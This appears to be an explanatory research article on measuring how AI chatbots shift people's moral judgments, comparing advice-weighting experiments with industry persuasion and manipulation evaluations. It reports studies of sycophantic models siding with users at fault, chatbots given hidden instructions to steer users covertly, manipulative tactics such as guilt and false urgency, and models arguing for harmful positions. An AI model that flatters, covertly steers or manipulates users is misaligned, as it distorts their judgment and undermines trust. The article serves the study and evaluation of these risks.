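| Dishonest, from AI | 4.59 | 32% |
| Dishonest, from a person | 4.58 | 39% |
| Expected if everyone is honest | 3.50 | 17% |

Dishonest advice increased lying, and advice from the AI had about the same effect on the average report as advice from a person. Knowing that an AI had written the advice made no difference (the average report was 4.61).

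Leib and colleagues didn't ask what people intended to report before the advice, so individual weights can't be calculated. The group averages give a rough equivalent. If the dishonest advice is treated as a recommendation to report a 6, it moved the average report (4.59 − 3.98) / (6 − 3.98) = 30% of the way to 6. Honest advice had no detectable effect, but it could have eliminated more than half of the lying without the experiment reliably detecting it. The group without advice overstated its rolls by an average of 0.48, so honest advice could lower the average report by at most that much, and the 95% interval includes a reduction of 0.27.

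People may have told the extra lies without changing their view of lying. Leib and colleagues suggest that bad advice can free people to break a rule without thinking less of themselves. Among participants who knew the source, those who had read dishonest advice rated overreporting as more justifiable than those who had read honest advice (41 versus 28 out of 100). They gave these ratings after reporting, so some may have been defending what they had just done. But 41 is on the disapproving side of the scale, so some of those who read dishonest advice probably lied while still thinking it was hard to justify.

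### When the chatbot already agrees

Suppose a man leaves a friend out of a group trip and asks a chatbot whether he was wrong. He thinks he was right, and the chatbot agrees. The advice matches his initial judgment (A = I), so the weight of advice is undefined. Yet he may come away less willing to apologize and more confident in his judgment, like the students who received advice close to their own estimates.

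This is a serious limitation because chatbots agree with users so often. For *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The 11 AI models they tested sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

They then ran three experiments on the effects of sycophancy, or excessive agreement or flattery. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either supported or criticized them. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives over eight rounds with a supportive or critical version of GPT-4o. Afterwards, everyone rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been, and how willing they were to repair the relationship by apologizing, trying to improve the situation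 or changing their behavior.

| Experiment | Felt in the right (supportive minus critical) | Willing to repair (supportive minus critical) |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone (804 people) | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, AI or human label (801 people) | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat (800 people) | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither the tone nor the label detectably changed these effects. Cheng and colleagues also analyzed messages that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of the messages written after a supportive reply, half contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with three quarters of those written after a critical reply.

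A weight of advice would compare the chatbot's verdict on who was right with the participant's own. It would leave out anyone who already agreed completely with the chatbot, and it would not cover the separate question of whether to apologize. The repair ratings and the messages could show an effect even in people who already agreed with the chatbot, and they matter more to the friend who missed the trip.

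The main weakness is that the study compared a flattering chatbot only with a critical one. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The difference between the groups therefore combines the effects of flattery and criticism. They left out a neutral group because readers often took neutral replies as approval. They also asked for ratings only after the conversation, so nobody can tell which group moved further from its original view.

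Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did compare flattery with a neutral chatbot. In a 1,099-person experiment on conflicts, a single flattering conversation did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that criticism may have produced a good part of the gap in the earlier experiments.

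### Influence without a recommendation

A chatbot can also influence a moral judgment without recommending anything. If the reader asks what the accountant could do, it might list reporting the boss, confronting him and looking for another job, but leave out an anonymous tip. It might describe the expenses as "fraud" or as "timing differences". If it helps draft the accountant's email to the boss, it might suggest opening with "I may have misunderstood". None of these has a position on the slider, so A doesn't exist. Researchers can still randomly assign people to different versions of the response and compare their average judgments.

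Teng and colleagues' experiment was of this kind. Their instructions told the chatbot never to reveal which way it was steering. To make participants stricter, it asked about matters such as foreseeable harm, and to make them more lenient, it asked about the pressure on the person they were judging. Participants found it about as convincing and likable as the neutral chatbot. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that participants hadn't noticed the steering, but it is weak evidence, because people can notice the steering and still like the conversation.

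Writing help can have similar effects. Teng and colleagues cite an experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues in which biased AI writing assistants shifted users' attitudes on social issues, even when the researchers had warned users about the bias.

Such effects may be small in any one conversation and still add up. If a person moves a fraction w of the remaining distance toward a chatbot's position each time, and nothing fades in between, the total after n conversations is

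share of the original distance covered = 1 − (1 − w)^n

With a weight of only 0.05, twenty conversations would take her 64% of the way. But if half of her total movement faded before each new conversation, she would level off at about 10%. How long effects last therefore matters at least as much as the size of a single weight.

Small effects are also very hard to detect in a single conversation. If someone gives a weight of 0.05 to advice that is 20 points from their first rating, their rating shifts by 1 point. If each rating contains noise with a standard deviation of 10 points, a before-and-after experiment would need about 3,100 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that shift.

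The alternative is to study many conversations. In their largest experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. The chatbot users discussed personal topics in 12 sessions over three weeks. Many of the topics involved possibly unwise actions, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the flattering one had no detectable effect on intellectual humility (people's readiness to accept that they might be wrong).

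The flattering chatbot did affect where people wanted to go for advice. Their usual preference for friends and family over the chatbot was 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale than with the neutral version. Participants were also slightly less satisfied with their contact with other people (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). The experiment didn't measure moral views, so it can't show whether small moral influences accumulate. But a person who asks a chatbot instead of a friend may hear fewer objections to her opinions, and that could change her views over time even if no single conversation does.

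### Asking about values directly

Researchers can also give people a questionnaire about their values before and after they use a chatbot. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) describes the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values as a common basis for this research. In the Schwartz Value Survey, people rate how important values such as equality or wealth are as guiding principles in their lives. In the Portrait Values Questionnaire, respondents read descriptions of people with different goals and rate how similar each person is to themselves.

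Schwartz arranges values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. Openness to change (independence and novelty) is opposite conservation (security and tradition). Self-enhancement (power and achievement) is opposite self-transcendence (concern for other people and nature). Analysts usually subtract a person's average rating from each of her answers to see which values matter most to her. If she rates every value one point higher the second time, her priorities haven't changed.

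These value questionnaires don't require a recommendation or an advice distance, so they can detect influence that the weight of advice can't. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), participants used one of three commercial AI models that offered decision support without telling them what to choose. With all three models, participants' reported priorities shifted toward openness to change and self-enhancement, and away from conservation and self-transcendence. Their values didn't become detectably more alike, because each person moved in line with their own conversation, so a test that looked only for growing uniformity would have missed the change.

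The shift had receded by the next task. A difference between questionnaires before and after a conversation may therefore reflect what is on someone's mind at that moment, and only repeating the questionnaire later can show whether the difference lasts. The answers are also self-reports and contain retest noise, as slider ratings do, so the study still needs a control arm.

Value questionnaires can also be too coarse. The accountant has to choose between honesty and loyalty, but Schwartz's survey counts both under one value, benevolence. A chatbot could permanently persuade a reader to put honesty above loyalty, and her benevolence score might not change.

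## How does it compare with existing persuasion evaluations?

AI companies and research institutes already run persuasion evaluations, which test how well, or how readily, an AI system changes people's attitudes or behavior. These evaluations don't use the weight of advice. In most of them, researchers instruct the model to win people over to a position. A chatbot that advises a reader about the accountant may have no such instruction and may only be answering her question.

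### Attitude change after reading or chatting

The most common design resembles a judge-advisor experiment in that people rate how much they agree with a claim, read or discuss an argument for it, and then rate their agreement again. In April 2024, Anthropic published an early study of written arguments that compared three generations of its Claude models. Among both small and large models, each generation was more persuasive than the one before. Arguments by the most capable model, Claude 3 Opus, were not significantly more or less persuasive than arguments by people.

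AI has since become more persuasive than people, at least in text. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten positions on UK policy. A computer then assigned them to a conversation with an AI model, a human persuader or, in the control arm, a chatbot that discussed a neutral subject. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. The policy conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants then rated the position again.

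| Persuader | Final agreement above the control arm, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 to 14 |

The human experts had strong incentives and time to prepare. The debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research. Forty-three of them later spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved by only about one point, which could be due to chance.

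The AI's advantage came largely from how much it could write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims strongly predicted the size of the effect (R² = 0.89). But the limit changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so the result can't show that the claims themselves made the difference.

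Reasons seemed to matter much less in the studies of moral advice, where Krügel and colleagues and Landes and colleagues found no detectable benefit from adding them to a bare recommendation. This may be because a debate about national policy can draw on an almost unlimited number of relevant facts, while a trolley story stipulates nearly all of them. The accountant's case is in between. A chatbot that makes 37 claims about whistleblower law, accounting rules and job prospects might move readers further than the few sentences most researchers have used.

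Hackenburg and colleagues also asked participants for new ratings 5 to 10 months later. Among those who answered, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

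Models differ in persuasiveness too. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least.

### Ranking a model's arguments against people's

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The safety report for OpenAI's o1 model (OpenAI, 2024) describes a test based on the forum. Models wrote replies to posts that people had already answered, and raters scored how persuasive the human and AI replies were. The test measures the probability that a randomly chosen AI reply scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. This probability was about 80% to 90% for o1 and three other models, below the 95% that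 OpenAI would have counted as clearly superhuman.

This kind of result can't be converted into points on a slider, because a model could beat 90% of human replies on a subject where even the best reply hardly moves anyone. The raters also judge how persuasive a reply seems, and the footbridge results of Krügel and colleagues suggest that this is a doubtful guide to its influence.

### Does the model try to persuade at all?

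*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) measures how often AI models try to persuade, instead of whether they succeed. Its Attempt to Persuade Eval covers 600 topics, including harmless opinions, conspiracy theories and mass murder. One model is told to argue for a statement, and a second plays a person who disagrees. A third labels each of the first model's messages as an attempt to persuade or not, and refusals are counted separately. The eval reports the share of messages in each category.

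No real person takes part, so the researchers can include topics that would be unethical to test on people. They also argue that an attempt that fails with one person may succeed with another. The labeling model's labels matched the majority view of three human raters 84% of the time, but a graded measure worked much worse. When researchers told a model to persuade at a strength from 1 to 100, the labeling model rarely identified the right number.

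OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted persuasion on 59 of 100 clearly harmful topics, although it refused every direct request for help with the same acts. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found that two newer models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, almost never attempted persuasion on such topics. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly all such requests. Its rate fell from about 90% to about 25% when the setting for how much it reasons before answering was raised from low to high.

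The weight of advice would not capture this difference between models. A chatbot that refuses to argue for cruelty gives no advice, so the formula has no value for A. A chatbot that complies could get a weight of 0 from every reader in an experiment and still be dangerous to the rare person who finds it convincing.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation tests

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measures both attempts at manipulation and their success. It defines manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens people's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. The 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, and gave a first answer from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that favored one side. The others exchanged at least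 five messages with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of persuading them. In half of these conversations, the model also had instructions to use manipulative tactics such as guilt, fear or false urgency.

Participants then answered again, so the data include the first and final judgments needed for advice weighting, but Akbulut and colleagues used them differently. For participants who started on the opposite side from the model, they recorded only whether the final answer crossed the midpoint to the model's side, which gives a switch rate. For participants who were neutral or already agreed, they recorded whether the belief grew stronger.

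They report the results as odds ratios. Suppose 30 of 100 opponents switch after chatting and 20 of 100 switch after reading the cards. The odds of switching are 30 to 70 and 20 to 80, and the odds ratio is

(30 / 70) / (20 / 80) = 1.7

Because the cards also argued for one side, a ratio of 1 would mean that chatting worked no better than reading, not that the advice had no influence. The results were strongest for investments and weakest for supplements. The supplement cards were unusually persuasive, which may partly explain why the chatbot added so little there.

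In the policy conversations, manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when it was instructed to use them and in 8.8% when it wasn't. The model changed policy beliefs about equally often with and without those instructions. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, but the researchers didn't randomly assign individual tactics, so they can't tell whether the appeals caused resistance.

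### What companies test now, and where morality comes in

Google DeepMind uses these tests to decide whether a new model needs additional safeguards. It introduced a danger threshold for manipulation in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025), and version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* still included the category. According to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro was more manipulative than the non-AI comparison but not significantly more than earlier models, and it did not reach the threshold. Kowal and colleagues point out that the odds of changing people's beliefs roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5, with very wide error bars. The test was too small to rule out a large increase.

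xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation alongside biological and cyber risks as a capability to assess. In an August 2026 report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes tests of whether the model produces disallowed content in difficult conversations. These tests evaluate the model's text and don't measure whether anyone's opinion changes.

None of the evaluations above measures how people's judgments of moral dilemmas change. Hackenburg and colleagues come close because they study charitable giving, but that is moral conduct rather than moral judgment. Many of the harmful topics in the Attempt to Persuade Eval are moral matters, but nearly everyone already agrees about them, and the evaluation doesn't record human judgments. The companies' focus on severe harm may explain the gap. Google DeepMind's (2026) threshold concerns models that someone could misuse to change beliefs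 and behavior in severely harmful ways. A chatbot that nudges millions of people to favor honesty over loyalty to a boss would not clearly meet that threshold, even if most of them never noticed the influence.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In experiments on attitude change, researchers ensure that the persuasive conversation takes place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion without that guarantee in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three US states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began.

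For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the user's opinion of a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot. In the final survey, some of these other participants had one open conversation with a chatbot that argued against their opinion, while everyone else discussed autumn.

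| Effect, in the direction the chatbot argued | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Points on a scale from 1 to 5 | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Percentage points on a yes-or-no vote | 1 | 21 |

The last row comes from an analysis the researchers added afterwards, in which they treated a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month as a vote and counted neutral answers as votes against. The effect estimated at 1 point could easily be zero (the 95% interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7), so the 21-to-1 ratio is much less certain than the roughly tenfold difference on the full scale.

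The covert chatbot rarely had a chance to argue. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. To estimate the effect on people whom the arguments reached, Velez and colleagues divided the average effect by the increase in the share who received at least one:

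0.034 / 0.51 = 0.07 standard deviations

This assumes that the hidden instructions had no effect on people who never received an argument. The result is still only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect, so rare exposure can't fully explain the difference. The covert arguments were also brief. Sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

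The comparison probably exaggerates the lasting difference. Participants rated their views immediately after the open conversation, but the covert arguments could have come weeks earlier. If the open conversation's effect faded as much as the AI's effect did in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, only about 0.05 standard deviations would remain after several months. Participants also recognized the open chatbot as an attempt to persuade them, so some may have changed their ratings because they thought the researchers wanted them to.

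Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies. Their conclusion applies less clearly to moral advice. A user who asks whether to report her boss has raised the subject herself, so the chatbot doesn't need to introduce it. She may also be easier to influence than someone with a settled opinion, because people often ask for advice when they are unsure. Neither the 1-point nor the 21-point effect is a good prediction of how far the advice would move her. To estimate how much chatbots change moral opinion in a whole population, researchers would need to know how often people ask for such advice and how much weight they give it.

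### How the methods differ

| | Advice weighting | Attitude change (Hackenburg) | Ranking (OpenAI) | Attempts (Kowal) | Manipulation (Akbulut) | Covert persuasion (Velez) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who initiates? | Usually the experimenter | The experimenter | Author of a forum post | A simulated user | The experimenter | The user, on any subject |
| Is the model told to persuade? | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, secretly |
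| Is a first judgment needed? | Yes | Yes, for the adjustment | No | No, the simulated user's is preset | Yes | Yes, to choose a side |
| Does the advice need a number? | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Is there a control arm? | Often not | Yes, a neutral chat | No, human replies are the comparison | No | Partly, one-sided cards | Yes, an unmodified chatbot |
| What is measured? | Share of the distance moved | Points of agreement, donations | Rank against human replies | Share of messages that attempt persuasion | Switching, strengthening, actions and tactics | Attitudes and opinions of the chatbot |
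| Is follow-up usual? | No | Sometimes, after weeks or months | No | No | No | Repeated surveys during the eight weeks |

Most entries in the first column describe what researchers usually do, and only the need for a numerical position is built into the method. A researcher could add a control arm and a follow-up to a judge-advisor experiment.

### Converting a persuasion result into a weight

If a persuasion study reports a starting average and has a control arm, researchers can estimate how much of the distance to the argued position the group moved. Suppose people start at an average of 40 on whether the accountant should report her boss. A chatbot argues that she certainly should, which puts its position at 100. Afterwards, the group that talked to it averages 6 points more than a control arm that also started at 40. The share of the distance is

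6 / (100 − 40) = 0.10

This is not the average individual weight. Suppose half the group started at 10 and half at 70, and the control arm didn't change. Each row of the table shows a different way to get an average movement of 6 points.

| What happened | Weight for those who started at 10 | Weight for those who started at 70 | Average individual weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone moved a tenth of the way | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
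| Everyone moved 6 points | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Only those at 10 moved, by 12 points | 0.13 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Only those at 70 moved, by 12 points | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The group result is 0.10 in every row because people who started further from the chatbot's position count more toward it. It equals the average of the individual weights only when those weights are unrelated to that distance. It also depends on where the researcher places the argument on the scale, as does any weight calculated for advice that doesn't include a number.

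The experiment by Velez and colleagues allows a rough conversion to advice weights. The chatbot argued against each person's opinion on a five-point scale, so most people started between 2 and 4 points from the end it argued for. The open conversation moved them 0.49 points, or between 0.12 and 0.25 of the distance. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved people between 0.01 and 0.03 of the distance. Oleksa's mean weight of 0.20 for moral advice falls within the range for the open conversation, although her participants discussed different questions with a chatbot that stayed much closer to their views.

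### What each approach can detect

Advice weighting is better suited than persuasion studies to ordinary advice that nobody intended as persuasion. If someone's view is already close to a chatbot's mild recommendation and she adopts it, her view barely changes, so a persuasion study would record a small effect. But if she adopts the chatbot's answer to every moral question, she is relying on it heavily, even though no single conversation changes her views much.

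Dividing by the distance also helps when people start in different places. In Hackenburg and colleagues' data, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who initially agreed less with the position and 3.7 points among those who agreed more. Some of that difference may arise because the second group had less room to move. A weight of advice accounts for the remaining room, though it becomes unreliable when hardly any is left.

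Persuasion evaluations provide much better evidence about the arguments themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the factual claims in a large sample of conversations and found that inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. When more of their partner's claims were false, participants were also hardly more likely to think it had made things up (r = 0.05). These are correlations, but they are worrying for moral advice. The weight of advice doesn't show whether the claims that moved someone were true.

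Advice weighting also doesn't measure intent. Two chatbots could recommend 80 and each receive a weight of 0.25, even if only one has secret instructions to discourage whistleblowing in other cases. Researchers can look for such instructions by comparing a chatbot's answers to the same question over time, or its answers across many topics. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors do this for political bias, and the same audits could cover moral advice without measuring anyone's opinion.

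## What would an evaluation built on this method require?

Suppose a regulator wants to know which of two AI models has more influence on people's moral judgments. That could mean which model is more convincing when both give the same advice, or which one shifts its users' judgments more in ordinary use, when each gives its own advice.

The answers could easily differ. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) put 220 contested questions, including moral dilemmas, to six recent models. All six argued at nearly full strength for whichever side they were told to take. They differed sharply when a user mentioned leaning one way on a policy question and wanted help thinking it through. GPT-5.6 Terra and two others mostly followed the user's lean, Grok 4.6 tended to favor its own side, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer reached no verdict in about 88% of replies. All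 six pushed their own views harder on moral dilemmas than on policy.

### A design for comparing two models

The following design addresses both meanings. It is an illustration, not an existing standard. The experimenter randomly assigns participants to five arms.

| Arm | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|
| Model A, assigned position | Recommends a number 20 points from the participant's first answer and argues for it |
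| Model B, assigned position | The same |
| Model A, own advice | Responds as it would to any user |
| Model B, own advice | The same |
| Control | Asks questions about the dilemma but takes no side |

Each participant rates ten everyday dilemmas, drawn at random from a pool of 40, on a slider from 0 to 100. The computer picks four that the participant rated between 20 and 80. The participant discusses each of these with the chatbot and then rates it again. In the assigned-position arms, the computer sets the chatbot's recommendation 20 points above or below the participant's first rating, with equal probability.

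Leaving out ratings near the ends of the scale guarantees room for advice that is higher or lower than the person's rating, but the study then can't measure how people respond when they are nearly certain. In some cases this would exclude many people. For example, a third of Oleksa's participants rated the accountant at 100.

The main outcome is the difference in average weight between the two assigned-position arms. The gap is always 20 points, so if participants move 5 points toward model A's number and 3 points toward model B's, the weights are 0.25 and 0.15, a difference of 0.10. Because the gap is fixed, averaging ratios and fitting a regression give nearly the same answer. In the control arm, the computer draws a recommendation the same way but never shows it. The average weight on this hidden number should be close to 0, and if it isn't, something is wrong with the procedure.

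The own-advice arms need a different outcome measure, because the models may not name a number or even take a side. Before testing a model's advice, Pradhan and colleagues made it choose a side on each question six times to find which side it favored. An experimenter could do the same, count movement toward that side as positive, and subtract the control arm's movement toward it. The result, in points, is how far an ordinary conversation moves people toward the model's own view.

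The models can rank differently on the two outcomes. Suppose model A's advice is usually 5 points from the user's view and gets a weight of 0.30, while model B's is usually 25 points away and gets a weight of 0.20. Model A has the higher weight but moves people only 1.5 points, compared with 5 for model B.

The experimenters should register the analysis in advance and report both outcomes with confidence intervals, for each dilemma as well as overall. They should also report how many people ignored the advice, adopted it or moved away from it, and publish the exact prompts, model versions and settings.

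### How many people?

The number of people needed in each arm is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / difference²

where SD is the standard deviation of people's average weights. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Oleksa's three groups had standard deviations between 0.27 and 0.32, so 0.30 is a reasonable value. For a difference of 0.10, this gives 2 × 7.84 × 0.09 / 0.01 = 141 people.

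| Difference in average weight | Difference in points, with advice 20 points away | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4 | About 36 |
| 0.10 | 2 | About 141 |
| 0.05 | 1 | About 564 |

Detecting a difference half as large requires four times as many participants. A study with 36 people per arm, about the size of Oleksa's, can reliably detect only differences of about 0.20 or more. The average advice weight in Oleksa's study was also about 0.20, so a difference that large is the gap between a model with typical influence and a model with none.

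Asking each person about more dilemmas may be cheaper than recruiting more people. Within a single dilemma, the weights in Oleksa's study had a standard deviation of about 0.59. If a person's four weights were unrelated, their average would have a standard deviation of 0.59 / √4 = 0.30, which is what Oleksa found. So most of the variation seems to come from how a person happened to respond to each dilemma, and little from some people being consistently easier to influence. If so, eight dilemmas per person would cut the required sample from 141 to about 70. The reduction could be smaller, since Schreiner and colleagues found large and consistent differences between people on another task, and participants may tire of answering more dilemmas.

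### Why a handful of dilemmas is not enough

The figure of 141 is right only for a conclusion about the particular dilemmas in the study. A regulator wants to know about moral advice in general, and one model may be better at arguing about money while the other is better at arguing about family. The uncertainty in the estimated difference then has two sources:

variance of the estimate = 2 × SD² / n + T² / k

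Here k is the number of dilemmas in the pool, and T is the standard deviation of the true difference between the models across dilemmas. Adding people shrinks the first term but not the second. Suppose T is 0.10. A model with an average lead of 0.10 would then lead by between 0 and 0.20 on about two thirds of dilemmas.

| Dilemmas in the pool | People per arm needed to detect a difference of 0.10 |
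|---|---|
| 4 | No number is enough |
| 8 | About 7,000 |
| 20 | About 232 |
| 40 | About 176 |
| 100 | About 153 |

The value of T is a guess, and the figures for the smallest pools are optimistic because so few dilemmas give a poor estimate of T. But the problem does occur in practice. In Oleksa's study, nearly all of the warm chatbot's advantage came from the accountant's case, and adding participants could not have shown whether four other dilemmas would have produced the same result. With 40 dilemmas and five arms, the illustrative study needs about 880 people.

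The experimenter also needs a source of dilemmas to sample from, because hand-picking 40 would defeat the purpose. One possible source is the 2,939 posts that van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected for *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. A random sample of these would cover a wide range of ordinary conflicts. Most posts would need rewriting, because they ask for a verdict on something the poster has already done instead of advice on what to do. They also tell only the poster's side, and in more than half of the cases the models tested in that paper blamed only the other person. A pilot survey could identify the cases on which people disagree, and the conclusions would then apply to cases of that kind.

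### A model's advice is not one fixed treatment

Unlike the pill in a drug trial, a chatbot's advice may differ between two people with the same problem. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured how easily this happens by giving four models from 2024 and 2025 the same conflicts in different forms. The models assigned blame to the narrator, the other person, both or neither.

| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
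|---|---|
| Nothing (the same question again) | 4% to 13%, depending on the model |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| Point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict instead of after | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system message | 22.5% |
| Free-form answer instead of fixed labels | 55.0% |

Trivial edits made no more difference than asking again, but the question format mattered a lot. In a larger sample that included the edited versions, a model's verdicts matched across all three formats in only 35.7% of cases.

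Much of the point-of-view effect may come from removing the signs of a Reddit post. The original posts were already in the first person, yet rewriting them as first-person stories without the forum's jargon changed 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for third-person stories. Whatever the cause, a model that reads about "Sarah, a junior accountant" may give different advice than it would give a real accountant who writes about "my boss".

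Changing a few words in a post can also reverse the models' advice. In one post, a man had tried to talk his anxious girlfriend out of drinking caffeinated tea. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three models blamed him.

The models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases when they had to start with a verdict from a fixed set of labels, but in only 9.2% when they could answer freely, which is how people normally use a chatbot. Some of the difference may be due to sorting errors, because another model sorted the free-form answers into categories, and two human raters agreed with each other on only 66% of a sample.

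Newer models have a similar problem. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. When the researchers put the decision directly to ChatGPT-5.5, it gave the charity the full £97 in all 20 attempts. In live conversations with participants, it suggested an average of £36.70, and it named an amount in only 63.9% of conversations.

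Using the direct answer as the advice would have given the wrong weight. Suppose someone plans to give £20, hears a suggestion of £36.70 and then gives £25. The weight is 5 / 16.70 = 0.30, but using the direct answer of £97 would make it 5 / 77 = 0.06. The evaluation therefore has to record what the chatbot told each participant. Its result applies to one version of a model with one set of instructions.

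### Scripted advice or live conversation?

Scripted advice avoids some of this variation. Everyone in an arm reads the same text, and the researchers can check its facts and match its length. Krügel and colleagues used this approach, showing participants saved ChatGPT answers. But a study that compares two models using one saved answer from each is comparing only those two texts, and another answer from the same model might have been more convincing. Researchers could save ten answers for each dilemma and assign them at random. Participants still couldn't object or ask questions, so the study wouldn't measure any influence from the chatbot's replies.

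When participants talk with an advisor live, researchers can include the advisor's replies in the test but lose control over the advice. Maier and colleagues randomly assigned participants to talk to ChatGPT-5.5, talk to another participant, or decide without advice. ChatGPT wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 64.5 for human advisors, and participants rated it much more trustworthy and convincing. But average donations were £25.80 with the chatbot's advice, £28.30 with human advice and £30.40 without advice, and the differences could be due to chance.

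This result doesn't show that people resist AI advice. The 95% interval for the chatbot's effect, calculated from the published statistics, runs from a reduction of about £10 to an increase of about £1. Many participants also heard little disagreement, because the chatbot affirmed what they were doing in 87% of conversations. In a live conversation, the user influences the advice too, so someone who gets the chatbot to agree with her will appear not to have moved.

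The content of a live conversation is also partly unique to each person. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, participants wrote advice about a dilemma after discussing it with a language model. Their writing resembled the messages the model had sent them more than those it had sent someone else about the same dilemma.

The assigned-position arms in the illustrative design are a compromise in which the experimenter fixes the recommended number before the conversation, but the chatbot can answer objections in its own words. The chatbot should be able to acknowledge a good point, since Oleksa's pilot participants resented one that never budged. The software should also save every message and any change in the recommendation, which Oleksa did not track.

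Researchers can learn more by asking participants for a rating after every message. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) did this in four-turn debates with GPT-5 for *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. About half of the participants barely changed their ratings. The rest changed theirs a lot early on and then moved partly back, which a single final rating would have missed. Repeated questions may affect people's answers, so it would be safer to ask only a random subset of participants after every message.

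### Can language models replace the participants?

An evaluation with 880 people is slow and expensive, and a company might want to repeat it for every new model. Using language models to simulate the participants would be much cheaper.

Simulated people can look convincing on familiar material. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) compared the ratings of 374 Americans with those of four models on 30 short moral scenarios. On the original wording, human and model ratings were almost perfectly correlated. The researchers then changed a few words in each scenario to alter its meaning. For example, a man who cut off an elder's beard "to shame him" now did it "to shave him". People's average ratings of the two versions correlated at only 0.54, but GPT-4o-mini's correlated at 0.99, so it had largely ignored the change. These models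 are now old, but the same test would be a good check on any model that replaces them.

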